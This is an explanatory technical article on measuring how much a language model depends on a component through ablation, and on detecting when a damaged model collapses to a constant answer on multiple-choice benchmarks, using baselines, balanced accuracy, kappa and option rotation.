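# Measuring how much a language model depends on a component, and detecting collapse to a constant answer

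## What is removed in an ablation, and how is the damaged model scored?

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To learn what a part of the network contributes, researchers often disable it and compare the damaged model with the intact one, an experiment called an ablation. The disabled part, or component, can be anything that can be switched off separately, such as a layer, an attention head, an expert (one of several parallel sub-networks that some models choose among for each token) or a whole processing pathway. Researchers usually score both models on a multiple-choice benchmark, a fixed set of exam-style questions. If the intact model answers 60% of them correctly and the damaged model 35%, researchers take the 25-point drop as the measure of how much the model depends on the component.

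A damaged model's score can be badly misleading. The model may give the same answer to every question and still get some right, so the score alone doesn't show what it has lost. How this happens depends on what the ablation removes and how the evaluator marks the model's output as right or wrong.

### Disabling a component

Most current language models are transformers, in which every token of the text has a vector (a list of numbers) that each layer updates in turn. Researchers call this running representation the residual stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes it as a shared communication channel that every component reads from and adds its result to. If a layer receives the vector h and computes f(h), it outputs h + f(h). Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block (or MLP) processes each token's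 vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

Removing a contribution is simple because the contributions are added together. The researcher disables a layer by passing h on unchanged, or a head by setting its output to zero before the addition. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces the head test to Michel and colleagues, who tried it in 2019 on the 144 heads of BERT, an early transformer, and found that most contributed very little to performance.

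An ablation can also remove a larger component, such as a whole pathway. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) tested two small models that combine ordinary attention with a mechanism that needs less computation. In Falcon-H1-0.5B, that mechanism is a state-space model, which carries a compressed summary of the text from token to token and runs alongside attention in each of the 36 blocks. Removing the state-space pathway leaves each block's attention and feed-forward parts working. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, the mechanism is linear attention, which is used in 18 layers, while the other 6 use full attention. To disable linear attention, Borobia and colleagues skipped those 18 layers entirely, including their feed-forward blocks. The Qwen ablation therefore removes more than linear attention, and they caution against comparing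 the size of the damage between the two models.

### What stands in for the missing output

A transformer has no blank value for a component's output, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, so every ablation has to replace the output with some value. Leaving the output out of a sum sets it to zero, which is one possible choice. The replacement value determines which question the experiment answers.

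A component's output on an input x can be split into its average over many inputs and a deviation specific to x. Zero ablation removes both. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses it as a deliberately aggressive test of what happens when a group of heads is completely off. Mean ablation replaces the output with the average, which removes only the deviation, so it measures how much the model depends on what the component computed about this particular input. The result depends on which inputs are averaged, because mean ablation preserves whatever is constant across them, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains. If they are all English questions with four options, any signal from the component that marks the text as such a question survives the ablation.

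Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the output it produced on a different input. The replacement is a value that occurs in normal use but doesn't match the current text. A well-chosen second input can make the test very specific. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses values from "The Louvre is in" to find which components handle the landmark, and values from an Italian version of the original prompt to find which ones store the language. When the second input is chosen at random, a single replacement gives little information, so researchers average over many. The result still differs from mean ablation, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes, because resampling averages the effects of many replacements, while mean ablation measures the effect of one averaged replacement.

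Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, ask instead how well the model could have done at best without the component. They search for the constant replacement that keeps the damaged model's predictions as close as possible, on average, to those of the intact model. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its expected damage is an average of the damage those constants do, which cannot be less than the damage done by the best constant.

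Li and Janson distinguish deletion, the loss of what the component carried about the input, from spoofing, where the replacement value feeds misleading information to later layers. A resampled value can make those layers treat the input as a different one. A value that conflicts with the rest of the stream can push them into states that never occurred in training. Zero is likely to do this because, according to *The Hydra Effect*, it typically lies outside the normal range unless training involved randomly skipping layers. The best constant deletes as much information as zero does, so any extra damage under zero is spoofing. Spoofing can account for most of the damage under zero. On a name-completion task in the small model GPT-2, the damage under the best constant was only 11.1% of the damage under zero for the median component.

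### Scoring one question

An evaluator who lets a model answer in its own words has to decide whether those words mean the same as the reference answer, and the best automatic tools for that judgement are themselves language models. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, call this the Key Problem of the field. Multiple choice avoids it by fixing the possible answers in advance. Take this question:

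> Which gas do plants absorb from the air to make sugar?
> A: oxygen, B: carbon dioxide, C: nitrogen, D: helium

*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ways to obtain the model's answer and gives their formulas.

In option-letter scoring, the prompt contains the question and the labelled options and ends with "Answer:". The evaluator reads the probability the model gives each letter as the next token. If A gets 0.10, B 0.35, C 0.05 and D 0.02, the evaluator counts B as the model's answer. It ignores the remaining 0.48, which is assigned to other tokens.

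In the **option-text** format, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator computes the probability of each full answer as a continuation. For an answer of several tokens, this is the product of the token probabilities. Suppose the right answer is "carbon dioxide", with probability 0.2 for "carbon" and then 0.6 for "dioxide", and the wrong answer is "oxygen", a single token with probability 0.15. The right answer has probability 0.12, so it scores lower, only because it is longer. Evaluators correct for this by length normalisation. Qian and colleagues divide the logarithm of the probability by the number of characters, which gives −0.15 for "carbon dioxide" and −0.32 for "oxygen", so the right answer scores higher. *LUMOS* (2026) averages the log-probability over tokens instead. Another correction subtracts the log-probability of the answer text without the question, since some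 phrases are likely in any context. In a hybrid format, the prompt lists all the options without letters, and the evaluator again compares the probabilities of the full texts.

One way to score the model is to have it write a reply and have a program look for an answer letter in it. The program in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) takes the first character of the first non-empty line if it is a valid letter. Otherwise it searches the lines from last to first for a letter standing alone, and if that fails, it returns the first character, whatever it is. Taken literally, the first rule misreads the correct reply "Carbon dioxide" as option C, which in this example is nitrogen.

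The scoring method affects accuracy even for undamaged models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Biderman and colleagues measured an accuracy of 40.2% for Falcon-7B with option texts and 25.9% with option letters. Mistral-7B did better with letters, scoring 72.4% compared with 50.1% with texts. With four options, the chance level (the expected accuracy of uniform random guessing) is 25%, so even an intact Falcon-7B appears to be guessing when it has to reply with a letter. Letter scoring requires the model to know the answer and connect it with the right label, and an ablation can damage either ability.

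Letter scoring and text scoring both force a choice, and this is their most important property when the model is damaged. The evaluator compares the options and takes the highest. *In Case You Missed It* (2024) describes this, for most kinds of question, as a form of constrained decoding, in which the model can select only from the given candidates. An ablation might damage a model so badly that it puts over 99% of its probability on a comma after "Answer:". The model would still give the letters some tiny probability, perhaps 0.0003 to A and 0.0001 to each of the others, and the evaluator would record A as a valid answer. If the evaluator also rescaled the four values to sum to one, as *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* does to measure confidence, A would come out at 50%. Scoring a written answer may expose the damage, because a string of commas contains no letter and counts as wrong.

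### Fixed text and free generation

Two further measurements do without options. Both are easiest to explain with a short sentence, "The sun rises in the east".

To measure teacher-forced likelihood, the evaluator gives the model this sentence and records the probability of each token given the true tokens before it. Suppose the model gives "sun" a probability of 0.1 after "The", "rises" 0.2 after "The sun", and the last three tokens 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5. Each prediction starts from the real text, even if the model would have given another word a higher probability earlier in the sentence. The name comes from a training method that *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) credits to Williams and Zipser (1989), and language models are still trained this way. A transformer can process the whole sentence in one pass because a mask hides all later tokens from each position, as *Soft Teacher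 Forcing* (2026) describes. Scoring option texts uses the same computation on a very short text.

Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number. The evaluator takes the negative logarithm of each, averages the results and applies the exponential function. In the example, the five probabilities multiply to 0.004, the average negative logarithm is about 1.10, and the perplexity is about 3.0. The model was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens at every step. Lower perplexity is better. On WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, Borobia and colleagues report an average negative logarithm of 2.03 for the intact Qwen3.5-0.8B, which corresponds to a perplexity of 7.6.

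In free generation, the model writes its own text, choosing each token based on the prompt and the tokens it has already produced. Given "The sun", it might assign a probability of 0.3 to "sets" and 0.2 to "rises". With greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, it writes "sets" and probably continues with "in the west". If the reference text were "The sun rises", teacher forcing would record the 0.2 and continue from "rises". The evaluator can also sample tokens according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can give different texts on different runs.

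### The inference from score to dependence

The drop in score, d, is the intact model's accuracy minus the damaged model's accuracy on the same questions. The usual reasoning is that d is how much the model depends on the component, but this assumes a lot.

Measuring dependence by ablation assumes that the damage comes from losing what the component computed. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, object that any disturbance of the same size at the same place might do as much harm. They tested this on image classifiers by scrambling the change that an ablation makes while keeping its size. In the MambaVision models, the scrambled version lowered accuracy almost exactly as much as the real one. Removing any comparable amount of the network might also have lowered the score, so a matched random control disables the same number of randomly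 chosen components. Li and Subramani count only the damage beyond that control as evidence that the components they test matter.

The inference also assumes that the rest of the network behaves as it did before the ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which do little until another head is disabled and then perform part of its function. In one case they cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so the drop badly understated what the disabled component normally does. Ablation also measures only how much the already trained model depends on the component. Borobia and colleagues stress that removing a component after training differs from training a model without it, and a model trained that way might have learned to perform well.

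Finally, forced choice limits how much damage d can measure, because a model that guesses at random still gets some questions right. A model that scores 60% on four-option questions before the ablation and guesses at random afterwards ends up near 25%. Its d is about 35 points whether the ablation broke only the link between answers and letters or the model's entire command of language. A model that has failed completely can also score above 25% if it always picks the same letter and that letter is correct for more than a quarter of the questions.

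## What does a model score if it gives the same answer to every question?

If a damaged model ignored the questions, its score would depend only on how often each label is correct and how often the model chooses it, so an evaluator could calculate the score without running the model.

### The accuracy of a model that ignores the question

Take a benchmark with K labels. Let π_k be the answer key share of label k, the fraction of questions whose correct label is k, and let q_k be the fraction of questions on which the model chooses k. If the model ignores the question, it chooses k just as often when k is right as when k is wrong. On the questions whose correct label is k, it is therefore right a fraction q_k of the time, and these questions add π_k × q_k to its accuracy. Adding up the labels gives

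> expected accuracy = π_1 q_1 + π_2 q_2 + … + π_K q_K

Suppose A and B are each the correct answer to 20% of the questions, and C and D to 30% each. A model that answers D 80% of the time and A 20% of the time, whatever the question, should score 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 20% = 28%.

The fractions q_k add up to one, so the expected accuracy is a weighted average of the answer key shares. If the key is balanced, every share is 1/K, so the expected accuracy is 1/K no matter how often the model gives each label. A model that guesses uniformly also has an expected accuracy of 1/K, whatever the key. A constant classifier always gives the same label, so its accuracy is exactly that label's share. The expected accuracy of a model that ignores the question can't exceed the share of the most common label, which researchers call the majority baseline.

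A guesser's score varies around the expected value, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points on 1,000 four-option questions. A constant classifier's score doesn't vary, because its answers aren't random.

### Constant-answer baselines of common benchmarks

Few answer keys are perfectly balanced. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) counted the correct labels in the popular benchmarks ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and MMLU, which has exam questions from 57 subjects. They left out the roughly 3% of MMLU questions with options that refer to other options, such as "none of the above". BoolQ consists of yes/no questions, and "yes" is the more common answer. A model that always answers "yes" would score 62.2% on its development set, according to *BoolQ* by Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019).

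| Benchmark | Labels | Accuracy of each constant answer (%) | Chance level (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, all subjects | A / B / C / D | 22.9 / 24.7 / 25.5 / 26.9 | 25 |
| MMLU, STEM | A / B / C / D | 21.4 / 23.8 / 25.9 / 28.9 | 25 |
| MMLU, social science | A / B / C / D | 21.7 / 23.4 / 23.8 / 31.1 | 25 |
| MMLU, humanities | A / B / C / D | 24.2 / 24.5 / 27.1 / 24.2 | 25 |
| MMLU, other subjects | A / B / C / D | 23.8 / 26.8 / 24.4 / 25.0 | 25 |
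| ARC-Challenge | A / B / C / D | 22.6 / 26.5 / 26.5 / 24.4 | 25 |
| CommonsenseQA | A / B / C / D / E | 19.6 / 20.8 / 19.8 / 20.6 / 19.2 | 20 |
| BoolQ | yes / no | 62.2 / 37.8 | 50 |

On MMLU as a whole, the scores for constant answers differ by at most 4 points, so a model that always gives the same answer scores much like one that guesses at random. But in the social-science part, "always D" scores 9.4 points higher than "always A". If disabling one component makes the model answer A every time and disabling another makes it answer D every time, the second component will seem much less important, although the model ignores the questions in both cases.

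A significance test against the 25% chance level makes this error worse. Zheng and colleagues' social-science part has 2,992 questions, so a uniform guesser's score has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. Always answering D scores 31.1%, more than seven standard deviations above chance, which would look like strong evidence that the model has retained some knowledge.

A constant answer's score depends on the answer key for the prompts the model receives. If the evaluator shuffles the options at random, every label is correct about equally often, and every constant answer scores about 1/K. *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues, 2024) shuffled MMLU's options and counted a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly in both the original and the shuffled order. All ten models lost points. Llama-3-70B-Instruct fell from 80.3% to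 75.3%, and Gemma-7B-Instruct fell from 51.7% to 38.0%. "Always D" is correct on 26.9% of questions in the original order and would be correct again on about a quarter of those after shuffling, so it would score about 6.7% under this rule. A uniform guesser would score about 6.3%. The rule removes most of the credit for lucky answers, but the constant classifier and the guesser still score almost the same.

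Part of the drop after shuffling may come from losing the logical order of the options. Gupta and colleagues found that more than 95% of MMLU questions had their options in such an order, such as ascending numbers, and they suspect that models benefit from it.

Zheng and colleagues moved every correct answer to the same position. If that position were A, a model that always answered A would score 100%. The change also affected intact models that only lean towards a letter. LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% with the original order, 68.2% with every correct answer at A and 41.2% with every correct answer at D.

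A data file can have the same effect by accident if it lists the correct option first in every question and the evaluator letters the options without shuffling them. Evaluators should check for this before using letter scoring on the single-answer version of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. The benchmark's original scoring method compares the probabilities of the option texts, so the order in the file doesn't affect the score.

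The baseline also has to be calculated on the questions the evaluator scores. In *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Rule-Based Heuristics in Solving Russian SuperGLUE Tasks*, Iazykova, Bystrova and colleagues (2021) worked with a Russian test set in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The set has no training data, so they took the label frequencies from a related dataset, where "follows" was the slightly more common label, at 50.9%. In the test set, "follows" was the less common label, correct for only 41.6% of the pairs.

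### BoolQ: a total loss that looks like a small one

BoolQ pairs yes/no questions that people typed into Google with Wikipedia paragraphs that contain the answers. Clark and colleagues' best model scored 80.4%, while a model that answers "yes" every time scores 62%. If an ablation lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 62%, it removes the model's whole 18-point lead over that baseline. Dividing the second score by the first would wrongly suggest that the model kept 78% of its ability.

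If the damaged model had answered "no" to every question, it would have scored 38%, and the same division would give 48%. The 38% score is 24 points below the 62% for always answering "yes", although neither model uses the question. Tossing a coin gives 50%. Guessing "yes" 62% of the time and "no" 38% of the time, to match the answer key, gives 0.62² + 0.38², or about 53%.

A ratio of scores hides all this, especially when the original scores are missing. In *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*, Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of Llama-3.2-3B on 100 BoolQ questions. A third party had pruned the models by permanently removing some of the neurons in their feed-forward blocks. The version with 20% pruning scored lowest, keeping 41% of the unpruned model's score, while the versions with 40% and 60% pruning kept 73% and 63%. Arora and colleagues don't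 treat these ratios as an effect of pruning, because they had not kept the unpruned model's score and warn that it may have been close to chance. A switch from mostly "no" to mostly "yes" could produce a jump like the one from 41% to 73% without any change in what the model knows, and the ratios alone can't show whether this happened.

If a model beats the majority baseline by too much to be luck, it is using something in the input, but that something may have little to do with the task. On BoolQ, Clark and colleagues found that BERT reached 64.5% when given only the question and 66.7% when given only the paragraph. Iazykova and colleagues wrote simple rules for a set of Russian benchmarks, based on cues such as sentence length or the presence of a particular word, and these often matched or beat large pretrained models. A model whose BoolQ accuracy falls to 66% after an ablation may therefore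 still respond to the paragraph's style but no longer be able to connect the paragraph with the question.

### Why averaging hides the collapse

Papers often report one average over several benchmarks, which mixes together their different constant-answer baselines. *SuperGLUE* (2019) introduced a set of eight language tasks with a single overall score. Always giving the most common answer scores 47.1 overall, which is 68% of BERT's 69.0 and higher than the 44.3 of a simple trained model that averages the vectors of the words in the input. On one task, which asks whether a pronoun refers to a given noun, BERT scores 64.3, slightly below the constant answer's 65.1.

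The same thing can happen in an ablation that uses BoolQ, MMLU, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA. A damaged model that always answers "yes" on BoolQ and D on the other three averages 33.5%, while one that always answers "no" and A averages 25.7%. BoolQ accounts for 6.1 of the 7.8 points between them. Uniform guessing averages 30% because the benchmarks have different numbers of options. A reader who assumes a chance level of 25% would mistake more than 8 points of the first model's score for remaining knowledge.

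Averaging also treats equal drops as equal losses. On BoolQ, a fall from 80% to 62% eliminates the model's whole lead over the best constant answer. On MMLU, a fall from 60% to 42% is also 18 points, but the best constant answer scores 27%, so the model keeps 15 points of its 33-point lead. Researchers can see the difference if they subtract each benchmark's baseline before averaging.

### Scores that correct for guessing

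The simplest correction rescales accuracy so that a chosen baseline b becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

> rescaled score = (accuracy − b) / (1 − b)

The rescaled score roughly estimates the fraction of questions a model can reliably answer. Suppose this fraction is s, and the model gives all the other questions a constant answer that is right a fraction b of the time. Its accuracy is then s + (1 − s)b, and solving for s gives the rescaled score. The estimate is rough because real models also have partial knowledge.

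The rescaled score depends heavily on b. If b is BoolQ's majority baseline of 62%, an accuracy of 80% becomes 0.47 and "always yes" scores 0. If b is the chance level of 50%, the same accuracy becomes 0.60 and "always yes" scores 0.24, so a model that always answers "yes" appears to keep 40% of the intact model's ability. "Always no" scores below 0 with either choice, although it is no less informative than "always yes".

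Balanced accuracy avoids this by giving each label equal weight. The evaluator computes the fraction the model gets right among questions whose correct answer is "yes", does the same for "no", and averages the two. A constant classifier gets 100% on one group and 0% on the other, so it scores 50%. With K labels, it scores 1/K. Any other model that ignores the question also has an expected score of 1/K. If it answers k with probability q_k, it gets an expected fraction q_k of the questions with label k right, and these fractions add up to one.

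Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two sets of labels, uses the same form as the rescaled score but takes its baseline from the model's own predictions:

> kappa = (accuracy − e) / (1 − e), where e = π_1 q_1 + … + π_K q_K

Here e is the accuracy expected from a model that chooses each label as often as this one does but ignores the question. If a model always gives the same label, its accuracy and e both equal the share of questions for which that label is correct, so kappa is 0.

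For two labels, the Matthews correlation coefficient measures the correlation between predictions and correct answers. It uses four counts: correct "yes" answers (TP), correct "no" answers (TN), wrong "yes" answers (FP) and wrong "no" answers (FN).

> Matthews coefficient = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and Iazykova and colleagues describe 0 as the performance of uninformed guessing. A model that always answers "yes" has no true negatives or false negatives, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. The usual convention is to report 0, and *SuperGLUE* lists 0.0 for always giving the most common answer on its diagnostic test.

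The table shows these measures for a version of BoolQ with 62 "yes" and 38 "no" answers in every 100. The intact model gets 54 of the 62 "yes" questions and 26 of the 38 "no" questions right. The "damaged but informed" model gets 62% of each group right. The scores for the two guessing strategies are expected values.

| Model | Accuracy | Rescaled (b = 62%) | Balanced accuracy | Kappa | Matthews |
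|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 80% | 0.47 | 78% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Damaged but informed | 62% | 0 | 62% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Always "yes" | 62% | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 (by convention) |
| Always "no" | 38% | −0.63 | 50% | 0 | 0 (by convention) |
| Coin toss | 50% | −0.32 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Guessing in proportion to the key | 53% | −0.24 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Two of the damaged models have the same 62% accuracy and the same rescaled score, but one still uses information from the questions. Balanced accuracy, kappa and the Matthews coefficient distinguish it from a model that always answers "yes". A 62% score on BoolQ is therefore a reason to suspect a constant answer, but not proof of one.

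The same three measures give identical values for the last four rows. They show that the answers carry no information about the answer key, but not whether the model repeats one label or picks at random. To distinguish these cases, the evaluator needs the prediction distribution, which is how often the model chose each label.

Other common measures make no correction for constant answers. The F1 score combines the fraction of "yes" predictions that are right with the fraction of "yes" questions that the model answers "yes", and "always yes" gets 0.77 on BoolQ. One of *SuperGLUE*'s diagnostic tests measures consistency by changing the gender of a pronoun and counting how often the prediction stays the same. A constant classifier scores 100% on this measure with an accuracy of 50%, so *SuperGLUE* calls a high consistency score meaningless unless accuracy is also high.

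### Failed runs in the training of BERT

Fine-tuning means continuing a pretrained model's training on a single task. When researchers fine-tuned BERT on small labelled datasets, different random seeds gave very different results, and some runs produced useless classifiers. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) adopts Dodge and colleagues' definition of a failed run as one whose final accuracy is no higher than that of a classifier that always gives the majority label. That baseline is 53% on RTE, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and 0 on CoLA, a grammar task measured by the Matthews coefficient.

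The average over runs hid how badly some of them did. With the standard recipe and 25 seeds, the mean accuracy on RTE was 50.9%, below the majority baseline, while the best run reached 67.5%. A run that always gave the less common label would score 47%, which also counts as failed under the definition. Mosbach and colleagues point out that low variation between runs doesn't guarantee success, since under some training settings every run ended below the baseline.

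Mosbach and colleagues also found that the training loss in the failed RTE runs stayed near −ln(1/2), or 0.69, which is the loss of a model that gives each of the two labels a probability of one half on every example. The models had not learned even their training examples. The researchers traced this to vanishing gradients, meaning that the training signal reaching the lower layers was too weak to change them. Smaller learning rates early in training and many more training steps raised mean accuracy on RTE to 67.3%.

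The failed models had also become worse at predicting hidden words in Wikipedia text, the kind of task BERT was originally trained on. Resetting roughly the top 10 of the 24 layers to their pretrained values often restored that ability. So a model at the majority baseline on RTE could still have lower layers that worked well for language, but one couldn't tell this from its accuracy.

*Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) later used the definition to discard runs that scored close to or below the majority classifier, and averaged five successful ones. Discarding failed runs is reasonable for comparing training methods when some runs fail by chance. In an ablation, the collapse may be the effect of disabling the component, so researchers need to keep these results and report how often they occur.

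## How do you see from the predictions that a model has stopped reading the question?

To tell whether a model still reads the question, the evaluator has to store its answer to every question, along with the correct label, the subject, the prompt and the probability the model gave each option.

### The prediction table

The evaluator uses these records to count how often each predicted label occurs with each correct label. The recall for a label is the fraction of questions with that correct label that the model gets right.

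On a test of 1,000 four-option questions in which each letter is correct 250 times, a random guesser scores about 25% and has a recall of about 25% for every letter. A classifier that always answers C also scores 25%, but its recall is 100% for C and 0% for the other letters.

A partial collapse is harder to recognise. Suppose a damaged model answers C blindly on 80% of the questions and gets 70% of the rest right. Its accuracy is 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 70% = 34%. If its errors on the questions it does read fall evenly on the three wrong letters, the table looks like this:

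| Correct answer | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C | Predicted D | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 5 | 205 | 5 | 14% |
| B | 5 | 35 | 205 | 5 | 14% |
| C | 5 | 5 | 235 | 5 | 94% |
| D | 5 | 5 | 205 | 35 | 14% |
| All | 50 | 50 | 850 | 50 | 34% |

A model that could answer 12% of the questions and picked a letter at random for the rest would also score 34%, but its recall would be about 34% for every letter, so we can detect the collapse from the gap between 94% and 14% recall.

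The table also shows that the model still uses the question to some extent. If it ignored the question, every row would have the same proportions of answers, apart from chance. Here every row has many Cs, but the model predicts A 35 times when A is correct and only 5 times in each of the other rows. It is right 70% of the time when it answers A, B or D, and 28% of the time when it answers C.

### Measuring how uneven the predictions are

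The bottom row gives the prediction distribution: 85% for C and 5% for each other letter. Normalised entropy summarises how evenly a model spreads its answers over K labels. If q_k is the fraction of answers that are k, then

> normalised entropy = −(q_1 ln q_1 + … + q_K ln q_K) / ln K

The normalized entropy of the predictions is 1 when they are spread evenly over the answers and 0 when the model always gives the same answer. For the partly collapsed model it is 0.588 / 1.386, or about 0.42.

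Total variation distance compares the distribution with a reference distribution p:

> distance = ½ × (|q_1 − p_1| + … + |q_K − p_K|)

Measured from the uniform distribution, the partly collapsed model's distance is ½ × (0.60 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.20) = 0.60, so 600 of its 1,000 answers would have to change to make the distribution even. A constant classifier with four options has the maximum distance, 0.75.

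The intact model is often a better reference, because it may already favour a letter. In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) found that the intact Qwen3-0.6B answered D 40% of the time, even though they had placed the correct option at each letter equally often.

A chi-square statistic tests whether the damaged model's distribution differs from the intact model's by more than chance. For each label, the evaluator squares the difference between the two models' counts, divides it by the intact model's count, and adds up the results. If the intact model chose each label 250 times, the partly collapsed model's statistic is 1,920, and anything above 7.8 is significant at the 5% level. The test is only approximate because it treats the intact model's counts as fixed and ignores that both models answered the same questions.

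With enough questions, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tested whether a Claude model favoured certain answer positions, using 29,580 answers to questions with five options in random order. The model chose each position between 18.8% and 22.1% of the time, and the test against a uniform distribution gave a p-value of about 8 × 10⁻²⁰. But the distance from uniform was only about 0.02, far too small to indicate a collapse. Evaluators should therefore report the distance along with the test result.

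The last measure is the spread of recall, which Zheng and colleagues define as the standard deviation of recall across labels. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) instead divides the lowest recall by the highest, which makes models of different accuracy easier to compare. This ratio is 1 when all labels have equal recall, and 0.15 for the partly collapsed model.

The table adds an intact model that makes its errors evenly. The guesser's figures are expected values.

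| Model | Accuracy | Normalised entropy | Distance from uniform | Spread of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 60% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 points |
| Random guesser | 25% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 points |
| Always C | 25% | 0 | 0.75 | 43 points |
| Partly collapsed | 34% | 0.42 | 0.60 | 35 points |

### When the distribution misleads

An even distribution of predictions doesn't show that a model reads the question, because the intact model and the random guesser differ only in accuracy. A model that does read the question can have a skewed distribution. For example, a perfect model would answer "yes" to 62% of BoolQ's questions, because that is how often "yes" is correct.

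A model that strongly prefers one letter can still have a lot of information about the answer in its probabilities. Khan and colleagues damaged Qwen3-0.6B by rounding its weights to fewer bits and tested it on 1,200 questions from four benchmarks. With 4-bit weights, it answered A 78% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 49.4% to 35.1%. They showed it each question in four orders, so that each option text appeared once at every letter, and averaged the probability of each text. This cancels a constant preference for A, because every text benefits from it once. Accuracy rose to 47.8%, not far below the 54.8% the undamaged model reached with the same averaging. With 3-bit weights, the model answered A 87% of the time, and averaging raised its accuracy only to 26.0%. The two damaged models had similar prediction distributions, but only the 4-bit model still had much usable information about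 the answers.

Pooling the subjects of a benchmark can hide a complete collapse. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) uses the usual MMLU setup, in which the prompt for each subject begins with five solved examples from that subject. A damaged model might always answer A after one set of examples and B after another. Suppose it gives a different constant letter in each of four equally large subjects with balanced answer keys. In the pooled table, each letter gets 25% of the predictions and has a recall of 25%, as for a random guesser, while the normalised entropy within each subject is 0.

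The evaluator therefore has to repeat the check for each subject, and for each prompt if the test uses several. The check needs some tolerance for subjects with few questions, because a random guesser's distance from uniform averages about 0.07 on 100 four-option questions.

Uneven recall can also come from the questions themselves. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) had models rate each MMLU option separately, without letters or the other options, so position could not affect the ratings. GPT-4.1 mini's recall was still only 77.4% for questions whose correct answer was D, compared with at least 83.5% for the other letters. In 41 of the 1,140 questions, the correct answer referred to the other options, such as "all of the above", so the model couldn't judge it in isolation. The correct answer was D in 37 of these questions. Without these questions, recall for D rose to 82.6%.

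### Rotating the options

Rotating the answer options tests directly whether a model's choice follows the letter or the content. The evaluator shows each question K times, where K is the number of options, and each time moves every option text to the next letter, with the last text going back to A. Each text therefore appears once at every letter.

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) gives an example in which Phi-3-mini is asked what type of energy a radiator gives off. The options are heat, light, solar and electrical. The model answered A in all four orders of the options, so it chose heat, then electrical, then solar, then light. A test in the original order alone would have marked its answer correct. In the other three orders, heat still received 32% to 44% of the probability among the options, but the option at A received more.

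A constant classifier is right in exactly one of the K rotations of each question, so it scores 1/K even if the original answer key is unbalanced. The evaluator needs two more measures to distinguish it from a guesser. Ok and colleagues define the flip rate as the fraction of questions for which the chosen text changes in at least one rotation. The same-letter share, which Khan and colleagues also use, is the fraction of pairs of rotations of the same question in which the model picks the same letter. The table assumes that the partly collapsed model reads the same 20% of questions in every rotation and chooses the same text each time.

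| Behaviour with four options | Accuracy | Flip rate | Same-letter share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the correct text | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Random guesser | 25% | 98% | 25% |
| Constant classifier | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Partly collapsed | 34% | 80% | 80% |
| Always chooses the shortest text | about 25% | 0% | 0% |

The same-letter share also detects a model that uses a different constant letter in each subject, because it compares the model's answers across rotations of the same question. The last row is based on the assumption that the correct option is no more likely than the others to be the shortest. This row shows a limit of rotation, since a model can choose the same option wherever it appears without using the question.

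Ok and colleagues prove an exact relation between flips and uneven predictions. If a model chooses the same text in every rotation, its K answers to that question fall once on each letter. Any unevenness in the pooled distribution must therefore come from questions that flip. If F is the flip rate and g_k is the fraction of answers to the flipping questions that are k, the pooled fraction is

> q_k = (1 − F) / K + F × g_k

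The standard deviation of the pooled fractions therefore equals F times the standard deviation of the g_k, which Ok and colleagues call the positional skew. In the partly collapsed model, the flip rate F is 0.8 and every flipping question gets the answer C, so the formula gives 0.05 + 0.8 = 85% for C and 5% for each other letter, as in the first table. A moderately uneven distribution can come from many questions with a slight preference for a letter or from a few with a strong one, and the flip rate distinguishes the two cases.

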